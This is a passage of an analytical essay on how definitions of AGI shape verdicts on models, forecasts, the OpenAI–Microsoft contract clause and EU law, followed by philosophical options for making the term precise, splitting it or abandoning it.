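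A model that succeeds on 30 per cent of attempts does worse than a person who succeeds on half when each gets one attempt. But if ten of the model's attempts cost as much as one of the person's, equal budgets give the model a 97 per cent chance of at least one success, assuming its attempts are independent. The extra attempts help only if someone can cheaply recognise a successful one, which is easy for code with automatic tests but hard for legal advice.

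In programming contests, people and AI systems can work under very different conditions. *How Prompt Style Affects AI Accuracy and Speed in Competitive Programming* (2026) compares an AI system with contestants at the International Olympiad in Informatics. The contestants had five hours a day for three problems, whereas the AI gave one response per run. The official scoring was the same for both, but no one could tell from the scores alone which side had the easier conditions.

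Some people would therefore compare people and AI systems under real working conditions rather than equal ones. A person would use her normal tools and knowledge of the job, and the AI system would run as a customer would run it. This makes sense for an employer, who cares about which option gets the work done rather than whether the contest was fair. It doesn't automatically favour the AI system, since on METR's code issues the realistic comparison is with the maintainer.

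Realistic conditions are hard to define, though, because they differ between workplaces and change over time. For a programmer, they now include an AI assistant. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can build AI agents for business tasks, had two people work under conditions matched to the AI agent's "as closely as practicable". They had a soft limit of four hours and could use Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8, the model that powered the agent.

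The agent scored lower than the better of the two people on most tasks, even though the comparison favored the agent by averaging its scores over three successful attempts. But the human scores measure what a person and an AI assistant can do together. If the person had left all the work to the assistant, the agent would in effect have been compared with itself. Better assistants also raise the human scores, so a model could improve every year and never reach "human-level".

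METR measures how long its tasks take people who aren't allowed to use AI tools. An engineer who has relied on an AI assistant for years will probably be slower without it than a similar engineer was before such tools existed. As more engineers come to rely on assistants, METR's rule may therefore produce longer task times, and so longer time horizons for the models it evaluates.

Matched conditions still seem better for claims about ability, and working conditions for claims about jobs, but readers need to know the conditions in either case. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI systems' chemical and biological abilities, developers should report the number of human participants, their qualifications and how they were recruited. They should also describe the resources participants could use and any differences between the human and AI tests. A developer without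 a human baseline should explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible and offer another point of comparison, such as expert judgement.

A developer can follow these rules and still have a poor baseline, such as four underpaid students, but readers would at least know to discount it. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checks three leading developers' reports from spring 2025 against the whole standard, which covers more than human baselines. All three developers' reports included several of the recommended details, but many details appeared inconsistently and a few appeared in none.

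## How far do verdicts, forecasts and legal duties change with the definition?

Anyone who knows the tasks, people and conditions behind a result can work out which definitions of AGI it satisfies. GPT-6 Astra is a good test case because its published results are relevant to several of them. The definition also changes forecasts of when AGI will arrive, and until April 2026 it affected how long OpenAI had to share its revenue with Microsoft.

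### One model, many tests

AGI Society finds no generally accepted test for AGI, so it compares Astra with the tests researchers have proposed since 1950. The table lists some of them. For Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace test, AGI Society cites only evidence from earlier GPT models. The other verdicts follow from the nature of the test, Astra's published results or, in the last row, Gary Marcus's own assessment.

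| Test | What the system must do | Verdict on Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation game | Pass for a person in a text conversation | Probably met, since an earlier model passed |
| Lovelace test | Create something its designers can't explain from its design | Open |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Learn unfamiliar games as efficiently as people do | Met with one harness but not the other |
| Nilsson's employment test | Do people's paid jobs | Not met; 59.3 per cent on one set of office tasks |
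| Wozniak's coffee test | Make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen | Untested; needs a robot |
| Marcus and Brundage's tasks | Succeed at eight of ten | Not met, according to Marcus |

The earlier model in the first row is GPT-4.5. Erika Johnson of the University of California San Diego reports that judges in a 2025 experiment there took it for the human 73 per cent of the time, more often than they did the real people.

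Most of the differences between the rows come from the task distribution *D*. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, told Information Age that there will probably never be a single test for AGI, because of the word "general".

Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), a Chinese commentary on why people still refuse to call Astra AGI, argues that the disagreement proves AGI has not arrived, because people would stop arguing if a system had crossed the threshold. That follows only if everyone has the same threshold in mind. People who disagree about whether AGI must pass the coffee test would still disagree about a far better model than Astra if it had no body.

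The verdict also depends on which system is credited with a result. Within days of the launch, OpenAI announced a proposed proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. AGI Society points out that a more capable internal model produced the proof, and that OpenAI used Astra only to formalise and verify it. In the schema, *a(t)* has to be the same system's score on every task. Otherwise a company could combine the successes of ten specialised programs and claim to have a general system.

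### Eight tasks out of ten

The last row of the table comes from a bet made in December 2024 between Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of generative AI, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists the ten tasks they agreed on and sets the pass mark at eight. Brundage put up $20,000 against Marcus's $2,000, odds that make sense for someone at least 91 per cent confident of winning. In January 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Brundage a 17 per cent chance.

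The two men say the list has four tasks for ordinary adults, two for experts and four for the most proficient people.

| Comparable people | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film; understand a new novel; write short biographies and obituaries without invented facts; learn almost any new video game within hours |
| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description |
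| The most proficient people | Write Pulitzer-calibre books; write Oscar-calibre screenplays; make Nobel-calibre discoveries; turn published proofs into a form suitable for symbolic verification |

A system that did everything in the first two rows would score six and would still need two of the last four tasks. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, a consultancy's commentary on Astra, objects that several of the tasks describe superintelligence rather than AGI. This is a fair criticism of *H* and *q*, because hardly anyone can write a prize-winning novel, and Marcus and Brundage say they drew the criteria partly from an essay about matching leading humans.

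Forrester also accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts, because Marcus helped write Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI and then turned to the ten tasks when Astra appeared. But the ten tasks come from a bet made ten months before that definition. Both standards already existed in September 2026, and Marcus chose the one that is harder to meet.

*On Progress Toward AGI*, an online discussion, quotes Marcus as writing that month that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks. The lack of success may only mean that nobody has tried. The bet allows for this because its judges should decide what is feasible with about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work per task, even if no existing system has attempted it.

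Astra's results come close to two of the tasks. It learned the small grid games of ARC-AGI-3 efficiently, but the bet covers almost any new video game and original puzzles set in that game's world. OpenAI also says that Astra formalised the Navier–Stokes proof, but the bet's suggested test is 20 papers from different areas of mathematics, all of which must be formalised. A system with a 95 per cent chance of formalising each paper, independently of the others, would pass this task only 36 per cent of the time. It would need about 96.6 per cent on each paper for an even chance. The formalisation task therefore sets a very high *s*, although the test as a whole allows two failures in ten.

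### The claim that human-level AI already exists

In February 2026, seven months before Astra, *Nature* published *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of UC San Diego. They answered yes for the language models of the time.

According to Johnson's summary of their standard, general intelligence requires breadth (ability in several domains, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning) and depth (strong performance within those domains). It doesn't require perfection or mastery of every task, which no person has. It also doesn't require a human way of thinking or superhuman abilities.

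Chen and his colleagues use three tiers of increasingly demanding evidence instead of a single test. The lowest tier consists of basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier includes gold medals at olympiads, PhD-level problems in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary discoveries. They find that leading models have reached the lower two tiers, and they don't require the highest because so few people reach it.

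They answer many objections by pointing out that people have similar limitations. Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, so general intelligence doesn't require control of a body. People have false memories, so occasionally inventing facts doesn't rule out general intelligence either.

Each of these answers is convincing alone, but they don't combine well. Hawking had an excellent memory. Some people with brain damage can't store new memories but can pour a glass of water and notice when it spills. A model that has no body or lasting memory and also makes up references has all these gaps at once, and no single person shows that this combination is compatible with general intelligence. Chen and his colleagues could reply that the model compensates with strengths no individual has, such as PhD-level answers in a dozen fields. That may well be right,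 but they would then be comparing the model with a composite of many people, while their conclusion is about matching individuals.

The frequency of errors also matters. An employer would keep someone who misremembers a date once a month, but not someone who invents a source every morning.

### The replies

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, the long version of their reply in *Nature*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus accuse Chen and his colleagues of changing what AGI means. They say the term originally referred to robust competence across many environments, including unfamiliar ones, and that success on well-known tests is poor evidence of this because developers train their models for such tests. They complain that models depend on people to set up tasks, check the results and correct mistakes. So they want *D* to include more new situations and *C* to allow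 less help.

This part of their reply is strong, though one would have to recheck it for each new model. Their examples predate Astra, which now does some long tasks with much less supervision.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues also argue that behaviour can't settle the question, because different processes can produce the same output. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to tell photographs with people in them from those without, and sorted new pictures correctly. This doesn't show that pigeons can reason abstractly, but a researcher could find out whether they can by giving them other problems, which would also be a test of behaviour. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also cite Legg and Hutter's definition as an authority on what intelligence originally meant, although that definition counts only what an agent achieves, not how it works.

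Their best example has the same difficulty. In a study of news sources, language models often gave the same final ratings as people but for different reasons. When the evidence was thin or contradictory, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models gave confident ratings. This serious weakness shows up in behaviour, so a test that took points off for misplaced confidence would detect it without anyone looking inside the model.

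Quattrociocchi and colleagues' economic evidence is less persuasive. They cite an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66 per cent over ten years. But even an intelligent system could have little economic effect, because that effect also depends on the system's price, on regulation and on how quickly firms reorganise around it.

In *AI and the human mind*, also published in *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) objects to comparing people and models by their outputs at all. He argues that nobody fully understands how the human mind produces intelligent behaviour, whereas we know that language models work by statistically predicting the next token (a word or part of one). In his view, this mechanism is enough to explain what the models do, so there is no need to credit them with understanding, and establishing AGI would require showing behaviour that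 the mechanism can't fully explain.

Vannacci says AGI is possible in principle, but it is hard to see how any computer could meet his condition, since a computer's behaviour always follows from its program and inputs. "Next-token prediction" also explains less than he suggests. It describes what developers trained the model to do but not how the model solves an equation, much as "survival and reproduction" describes what evolution selected people for but not how they solve one. Bergen, who co-wrote the comment with three others, concedes that researchers lack a detailed account of how the models' abilities emerged.

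The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) objects that Chen and his colleagues slip from "general intelligence" to "Artificial General Intelligence" as if the two were the same. Many people could accept that a model has some general intelligence, as a child does, and still deny that it is AGI as OpenAI's charter defines it.

| What the two sides disagree about | Slot |
|---|---|
| Whether established tests are enough or the tasks must be new | *D* |
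| How many gaps a general system may have | *s* |
| Whether to compare it with one person, a composite or the best people | *H* and *q* |
| How much help people may give it | *C* |
| Whether it matters how the system produces its answers | None of the five; the quantity scored |

Better models could settle the disputes in the first and fourth rows in Chen's favour, because a system can improve at new tasks and need less help, but no improvement in the models could satisfy Vannacci.

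### Forecasts

The clearest evidence that wording affects forecasts comes from a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by AI Impacts, a research group, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). The survey asked some of the researchers when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined forecast gave this a 50 per cent chance by 2047. The survey asked others when machines would be able to do the same for every occupation, which it called full automation of labour, and their combined forecast gave that a 50 per cent chance by 2116.

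An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every job. Full automation of jobs should therefore come no later than machines that can do every task, but the survey's forecast for it was 69 years later. The survey assigned researchers to the two questions at random, so the two groups should have held much the same beliefs about AI, and nearly all of the difference must come from the wording.

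It isn't clear why the wording matters so much. Perhaps "every task" makes people think of tasks they see AI doing now, while "every occupation" makes them think of surgeons and plumbers. Some may also have considered when society would allow such automation, although the survey asked only about what would be feasible. The change of wording made five times as much difference to the forecast as the year between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when ChatGPT was released and the date for "every task" moved from 2060 to 2047.

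The forecasting site Metaculus has two questions about AGI that spell out their tests. For "weakly general AI", a single system has to

- pass a fairly easy version of the Turing test;
- score at least 90 per cent on sentences whose pronouns are hard to interpret;
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam;
- explore all 24 rooms of the first level of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play.

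The harder question also requires a single system. That system must pass a two-hour Turing test with images and sound, assemble a complicated model car, average 90 per cent on MMLU with at least 75 per cent in every subject, and solve 90 per cent of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt. The car matters most here because it requires robotics, so a language model could get full marks on everything else and still not qualify.

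In June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute published a survey with a more demanding definition, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Its AGI has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. (Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record in forecasting.)

| Forecasters | What has to happen | Median date |
|---|---|---|
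| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 2047 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2116 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | Weakly general AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system, including the model car | October 2032 |
| Experts, 2026 | Better than the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 |
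| Superforecasters, 2026 | The same | 2047 |

The last two rows share a definition, so the three years between them reflect a difference in belief. The Metaculus rows come from crowds of similar size on the same site, probably with many of the same people, so the four years between them are mostly due to the criteria. The 18-year gap between Metaculus's 2032 and the experts' 2050 is much less informative, because both the people and the definition differ. Someone would have to ask both groups about both definitions to find out how much each difference contributes.

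The institute's dates are also conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the median expert considered 80 per cent likely. Without that condition, the chance of AGI by 2050 falls from 50 per cent to about 40 per cent (0.8 × 0.5).

Even a detailed forecast can leave its target unclear. Anthropic expects "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* describes this as a system that exceeds the most capable humans, works by itself on tasks that take days or weeks, and can run as millions of copies at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Redwood Research says it is still not entirely clear whether the term covers a fairly broad range of capability. If a model in 2027 surpassed the best mathematicians and programmers but wrote mediocre novels, Anthropic's supporters could call the forecast correct and its critics could call it wrong,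 even if both agreed on what the model could do.

### The contract between OpenAI and Microsoft

A vague definition can have much more serious consequences in a contract than in a forecast, where it causes little more than argument. When Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, their agreement included an unusual clause under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the clause over the next seven years.

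The contract apparently repeated the definition in OpenAI's charter almost word for word. TechYes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* reports that it became public as an exhibit in the court case between Elon Musk and Sam Altman. The phrase "most economically valuable work" is a very loose trigger for ending commercial rights because it doesn't specify how to count the work. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early.

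In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that, under a 2023 agreement, AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. The Decoder describes this as an extra condition on top of the charter's definition.

The number makes sense as a contract term, because investors would lose their rights only after OpenAI could pay them in full, but it is a poor measure of general intelligence. Profits depend on competition and prices, so a rival that gave away an equally good model could delay "AGI" by years without changing what OpenAI's model can do. The condition was also less precise than it looks, because it referred to the ability to generate profits, and someone would still have had to estimate what a system could earn.

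Under the October 2025 agreement, an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI, but OpenAI (2025) didn't name the panel's members or the test they would apply. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* asked how such a group would decide. The outcome could have depended on who was chosen, since Chen and Marcus would have given opposite verdicts on the same model.

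Until the panel confirmed AGI, OpenAI had to share revenue with Microsoft, and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products were exclusive. Microsoft also had access to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel's verdict or 2030, whichever came first. Confirmation would end the exclusivity but no longer the rights themselves, which ran until 2032. OpenAI therefore still had reasons to want an early confirmation and Microsoft a late one, though Microsoft had less to lose than before.

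| Agreement | Test for AGI | Who decided | What depended on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | The charter's definition (reported) | OpenAI | Microsoft's commercial rights |
| 2023 | The same, plus the ability to generate about $100 billion in profit (reported) | OpenAI | Microsoft's commercial rights |
| October 2025 | Not announced | OpenAI, then an expert panel | Revenue sharing, exclusivity, access to research methods |
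| April 2026 | None | Nobody | Nothing in the announced terms |

Microsoft and OpenAI said in a joint statement on Microsoft's blog in February 2026 that the definition and the process were unchanged. Two months later they amended the agreement again. According to OpenAI (2026), its payments to Microsoft now run until 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", with a cap on the total, and Microsoft's licence lasts until 2032 but is no longer exclusive. The announcement doesn't mention AGI. Willison and Directions on Microsoft (2026) both conclude that the clause no longer applies.

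The companies replaced a condition that nobody knew how to check with dates, which are easy to check. Huxiu reports that when a reporter at Astra's launch asked Brockman whether OpenAI was officially declaring AGI, he replied that the term was no longer tied to the agreement with Microsoft. Under the previous terms, an official declaration would have put Astra before the expert panel, with revenue at stake. By September, it would have had no such consequence. That makes Brockman's statement weaker evidence than it would have been a year earlier, though it doesn't show that he was insincere.

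### "General-purpose" models in EU law

The EU's AI Act also attaches duties to the word "general", but it sets a much lower bar. It defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The definition doesn't mention human performance, so it doesn't use *H* or *q*. Developers who put such a model on the EU market must, among other things, document how they built it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

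"Significant generality" is as hard to check as "most economically valuable work", so the European Commission published guidelines in July 2025 that use a proxy. Under these guidelines, a model should normally count as general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate text, generate speech, or turn text into images or video.

By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token of training data. A model with 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens would need 6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²), or 8.4 × 10²² operations, just below the threshold. With 3 trillion tokens it would need 1.26 × 10²³ and exceed the threshold, although users might hardly notice the difference.

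Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations in 2020, so it would qualify too. Every definition of AGI discussed here requires more, except perhaps Agüera y Arcas's.

The proxy has practical advantages. Developers can calculate the compute before they start training, so they know which rules will apply. Nobody has to choose a list of tasks, recruit people for a human baseline or argue about the harness. The condition on outputs excludes large models that only forecast the weather or play chess.

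But compute measures the resources used to train a model rather than the range of tasks it can do. As training methods improve, developers can get the same abilities with fewer operations, so a fixed threshold will miss a growing number of capable models. It can also include narrow models, such as a large system that only transcribes speech, which produces text and may exceed 10²³ operations.

The Commission anticipated both problems. A model above the threshold doesn't count if it lacks significant generality, and a model below it can count if it is general enough. This makes the rule fairer but less certain, because in those cases the developer and the regulator still have to argue about the wording of the Act. Such disputes will probably be rare, since most large language models are far above the threshold and obviously do many things. A transcription company with a very large model would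 have to show that its system is narrow, which would require a list of tasks.

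## Should the words be made precise, split up or abandoned?

Microsoft and OpenAI stopped arguing about AGI by removing the word from their contract. Researchers, journalists and governments still use it. They could define it precisely, replace it with several words or drop it, and the best choice depends on what is wrong with it. Philosophers distinguish at least four kinds of problems a word can cause.

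### Four kinds of trouble

A vague word, such as "tall", has no exact boundary, so nobody can name the centimetre at which a man becomes tall. People can make it precise by agreeing on a number, such as 1.835 metres, the example in *Open Texture and Analyticity* (Shapiro and Roberts, 2019). An ambiguous word, such as "bat", has several separate meanings, and people can fix this by using a different word for each.

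In 1945 the philosopher Friedrich Waismann described a third kind of trouble, open texture. A word has open texture if a case could arise that its past use doesn't settle. Waismann imagined a cat that grew to a gigantic size or came back from the dead, and asked whether it would be a strange cat or a new species. Shapiro and Roberts also quote a more realistic example from Simon Blackburn. For most of history, the woman who produced the egg also carried the child. Once doctors could divide these roles between two women, it became pointless to ask which was the "real" mother, because nobody had ever needed the word to distinguish the roles.

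Waismann thought more accurate rules could remedy vagueness but not open texture, since nobody knows in advance where the gaps are. The line between the two is unclear, and Shapiro (2025) admits that the usual definition of open texture seems to fit borderline cases of vague words too.

Claims about AGI have all three problems. "Most tasks" is vague, and "general" can mean breadth or adaptability. The open texture comes from human abilities tending to arrive together. Someone who can explain a difficult book can usually also remember yesterday's conversation, so nobody had to decide which of the two made her intelligent. But GPT-5 got full marks for reading and writing and zero for storing memories. Waismann himself listed intelligence, along with truth and time, among the concepts that "elude our efforts to pin them down".

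Science sometimes closes such gaps. Waismann imagined a metal that passed every test for gold but emitted a new kind of radiation. Chemists now define gold by its atomic number, so they could decide whether the metal was gold by counting its protons. If general intelligence were a natural kind like gold, researchers could discover its boundary instead of choosing it. The general factor in test scores is the best candidate for such a discovery, but it could have several causes, so it doesn't yet define intelligence the way atomic number defines gold.

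The fourth kind of trouble, essential contestedness, arises when people disagree about which features of an achievement matter most.

| Trouble | Everyday example | In claims about AGI | What helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | How tall is "tall"? | How many tasks are "most"? | A threshold |
| Ambiguity | "Bat" | Breadth or adaptability | Separate words |
| Open texture | "Mother", once doctors could transfer eggs | Excellent reading without lasting memory | Revising the definition as cases appear |
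| Essential contestedness | "Art" | Which abilities deserve the title | An accepted way to decide, if there is one |

### Gallie's champions

In *Essentially Contested Concepts*, the philosopher W. B. Gallie (1956) compares two arguments about a painting. People who argue about whether it is in oils or tempera agree on what oil paint is, but those who argue about whether it is a work of art often disagree on what art is. Even after the two sides notice that they are using the word "art" differently, each goes on insisting that its own use is the proper one. Gallie claims that such disputes can be genuine, with good arguments on every side, even though no argument can end them.

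He illustrates this with an imaginary bowling championship. There are no points, judges or final match, and the champions are whichever team plays best. One team concentrates on speed, another on direction and another on spin, although every bowler needs some of each. Each team's supporters call their own team the champions and try to win over the other teams' supporters.

Gallie lists seven conditions for an essentially contested concept. "General intelligence" meets some of them easily.

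| Gallie's condition | "General intelligence" |
|---|---|
| The term credits someone with a valued achievement | Met |
| The achievement has several parts | Met |
| People can reasonably rank the parts differently | Met |
| New circumstances can change what counts as the achievement | Met |
| Users know that others dispute their use, and understand the rival criteria | Partly met |
| All users accept the authority of an original example | Doubtful |
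| Competition between the uses helps to develop the achievement | Doubtful |

The first condition holds because intelligence is what philosophers call a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) compare it to health. Someone who defines intelligence has to decide which behaviour is desirable, just as a doctor who defines health has to decide which states of the body are good. The word "AGI" expresses praise for a system's ability even when used by people who dread AGI, because they fear it for how able they expect it to be.

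The fifth condition is only partly met. Marcus and the *Nature* authors who disagree with him know each other's criteria well, but many other people use the word without realising that others mean something else by it.

The original example would presumably be human beings. Defenders of the view that AGI is already here, quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, call humans "paradigm examples of general intelligence". LeCun and his co-authors deny that humans are general at all, but they still use humans as a reference by requiring their own proposed system to beat them at every human task. Gallie was fairly relaxed about the condition that a concept have an original example, and for democracy he accepted a vague tradition of revolts and reforms. But Evnine (2014) argues in *Essentially Contested Concepts and Semantic Externalism* that this condition is the key to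 the whole theory.

The last condition is doubtful for a different reason. Competition for the title of AGI rewards exaggeration, and Gallie warned that this kind of competition could do more harm than good. Rivalry has also produced better tests, since ARC Prize designed its games partly to expose what tests of trained skill miss.

Gallie uses the last two conditions to tell a contested concept from a confused one. Without a shared example, the bowling teams might be playing two games, fast bowling and straight bowling, under one name. In *The Dual Character of Essentially Contested Concepts*, Pennanen describes this as a chief worry about the theory, because it is hard to see why two groups that apply different criteria should count as sharing one concept.

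Giving each side its own word would partly test whether the dispute over "AGI" comes only from the term's ambiguity. If Chollet spoke only of "efficient learners" and OpenAI only of "economic substitutes", they would probably still disagree about which of the two the field should try to build, and that is a disagreement about values.

### Marcus and the moved goalposts

In *The Five Stages of AGI Grief*, Marcus says the definition of AGI has been reasonably clear for a long time and that other people keep changing it. In 2023 he described AGI as a flexible, general intelligence with "resourcefulness and reliability comparable to (or beyond) human intelligence". Goertzel and Legg approved the wording, and Peter Voss, another early user of the term, accepted it.

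He accuses others of defining AGI by economically valuable work, defining it by profits, stretching the definition to fit whatever current systems can do, and writing whole essays about AGI without defining it. His best argument is against defining it by economically valuable work. A company could automate every job in the economy one at a time, with a separate program for each. That would transform society, but none of the programs would be general.

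The history is more complicated than Marcus suggests. OpenAI's charter dates from 2018, five years before his own wording. Gubrud's 1997 description, the earliest known, already mentioned operations that would otherwise need human intelligence, which is close to the charter's idea of replacing human work.

His definition also leaves the five slots almost empty. It uses "general" to explain "general", and it doesn't specify which humans "human intelligence" refers to. Marcus fills the slots with concrete tasks. He says his goalposts have not moved, but while his wording has stayed the same, the tasks have changed. A bet that he and Ernest Davis offered Elon Musk included working as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen. Neither his later bet with Brundage nor the definition he helped Hendrycks write includes cooking. He may have had good reasons for each change.

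### An exact replacement

Another option Gallie mentions is to propose a meaning that everyone might agree to use from now on. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap used the term "explication" for one version of this, in which a loose everyday concept is replaced with an exact one made for a purpose. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, a June 2026 preprint by J. E. Aguilera Briones, lists four qualities of a good replacement: similarity to the old concept, exactness, fruitfulness and simplicity.

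Physicists' concept of temperature is a good example of making a word precise. It is similar enough to "warm", since boiling water has a higher temperature than ice, but a metal spoon feels colder than a wooden one at the same temperature. People accept the difference because a number on a thermometer is so useful. The EU's threshold of 10²³ operations for general-purpose models is also exact and simple, but it is much less similar to what people mean by "general".

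The best case for explication is that it lets people work without first settling what intelligence is. A forecaster, a regulator and a judge can each use a definition that suits their purpose. For example, a threshold that triggers safety precautions should be low, because a false alarm is better than a missed danger, but a contract that ends someone's rights needs a threshold that avoids false alarms. No single definition could serve both well, so explication tends to split the word.

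The main objection to making the words precise is that a precise definition can still measure the wrong thing. Someone who thinks learning matters most has no reason to accept even a precise definition based on wages. People adopted temperature because the thermometer was useful to everyone and nobody lost a prize by it, whereas a definition of AGI can rule out a company's claim to have built it.

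### Profiles without a verdict

Another way to split the word is to report many abilities separately, as Google DeepMind's ten-faculty profiles do. This suits systems whose abilities are very uneven. A buyer can see that a model reads well but remembers badly, a difference the label "AGI" would hide whether or not it was accurate. She can then decide how much weight to give each ability.

A profile still depends on which abilities someone chose to list. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues note that Morris and colleagues leave physical tasks out of their levels of AGI without explaining why, although such tasks are no harder to test. The choice of scale also affects how a profile looks. Scientific American observes that people seem even only because they set the standard. If 50 means the median person on every ability, that person's profile is flat by definition, and any system with different strengths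 looks jagged.

The more serious objection is that some decisions need a yes or a no. A regulator can't half-apply a licensing rule to a model with four high scores and six low ones. To decide, the regulator has to say which combinations of scores qualify, which reopens the disputes over weights and minimum scores.

### The fuzzy cloud

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, argues that "AGI" used to be a good word but no longer is. She compares the concept to a cloud of related points. From far away, people can gesture at the cloud without saying which part they mean. In the early 2000s, calling AI "general" was informative enough because it distinguished it from the programs of the day, which did things like read zip codes or filter spam.

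Toner adds that the differences between definitions might never have mattered if AI had progressed smoothly, say from the level of a mouse to a chimpanzee and then to a human. A system would then have met all the definitions at about the same time. Because progress has been uneven, today's systems meet some definitions and fall far short of others, so two people who say "AGI" may mean very different things. This fits Waismann's account well, since the word depended on abilities arriving together, and they have arrived at different times.

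She would replace the word according to what people want it for. Some want to say that AI still has a long way to go, and for them she suggests "superintelligence", which is also fuzzy but still far enough away to point at. Others want to say that everything will change after a certain point. She asks them to name the point and the reason, and gives four examples:

- fully automated AI research, which could set off very rapid progress;
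- AI as adaptable as humans, which could cause massive job losses;
- AI that no longer needs people to supply its energy or chips;
- AI that is conscious or otherwise deserves moral consideration.

Naming a mechanism is an improvement because a listener can then disagree with it. Someone who hears "AGI will cause mass unemployment" has to guess what the speaker has in mind, but if the speaker says "AI as adaptable as humans" instead of "AGI", the listener can reply that adaptable robots might still cost more than people.

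The objection is that several of the replacements are just as hard to apply. "As adaptable as humans" doesn't specify which humans or which tasks, and people disagree even more about consciousness than about intelligence. "Superintelligence" will also get vaguer as AI gets closer to it, and a commenter on Toner's post said misleading definitions of it were already appearing. Toner also offers some unmistakable milestones, such as civilisation's energy output growing tenfold every year. These are clear because they come so late, so they are little use to a government that wants to prepare.

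### A goal to give up

Toner's complaint is about communication. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, think that treating AGI as a goal also harms research. They describe six traps that make it harder for researchers to choose good goals, and argue that talk of AGI makes each one worse.

The first trap is the Illusion of Consensus. Because everyone uses the same word, people assume that they want the same thing and don't discuss what the field should aim for. Another trap, Presuming Value-Neutrality, is treating a choice about values as purely technical. One of the paper's examples is Legg and Hutter's measure of universal intelligence, whose formula looks neutral but reflects a view of what is worth being good at.

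The trap called "Supercharging Bad Science" is that almost any result can count as progress towards AGI if nobody has defined it. The paper distinguishes exploratory research, which looks for something interesting, from confirmatory research, which tests a hypothesis stated in advance. A researcher who tries 20 things, finds one that works and presents it as a planned test of "general reasoning" has confused the two, and a vague goal makes this hard to spot.

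In the Goal Lottery, a goal wins because of luck or money. For example, deep learning revived in the 2010s partly because the available chips happened to suit it. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues put OpenAI's economic definition and the race for top benchmark scores in this category, and are sceptical even of ARC for the same reason.

The trap of Generality Debt is named after technical debt, the shortcuts in software that take more work to fix later. Developers who promise a tool for everything can put off deciding what it is for, and therefore what would count as safe or good enough. The paper lists eight meanings of "general" in machine learning, including the variety of tasks and whether the results surprise people. The last trap, Normalized Exclusion, is that the field leaves out some communities and academic disciplines when it sets its goals.

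Blili-Hamelin and colleagues don't object to a concept just because it is contested. They cite the view that privacy is essentially contested, and that this is useful because arguing about privacy lets the concept adapt to new technology. They want people to argue openly about AI's goals, pursue several specific goals by different routes, and include more kinds of people in the discussion.

Their evidence that AGI makes things worse is mainly examples. Researchers were already chasing scores on ImageNet and GLUE without mentioning AGI, so dropping the word might change less than they hope. They also suggest that if the field needs one unifying goal, it could be "supporting and benefiting human beings". This is a better goal, but it is even vaguer than AGI, and people would just as easily assume they agreed on what it meant, which is the Illusion of Consensus again. The recommendation to set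 specific goals is much stronger, because a team trying to halve the errors in medical transcripts will know whether it has succeeded.

### Phlogiston or word processor?

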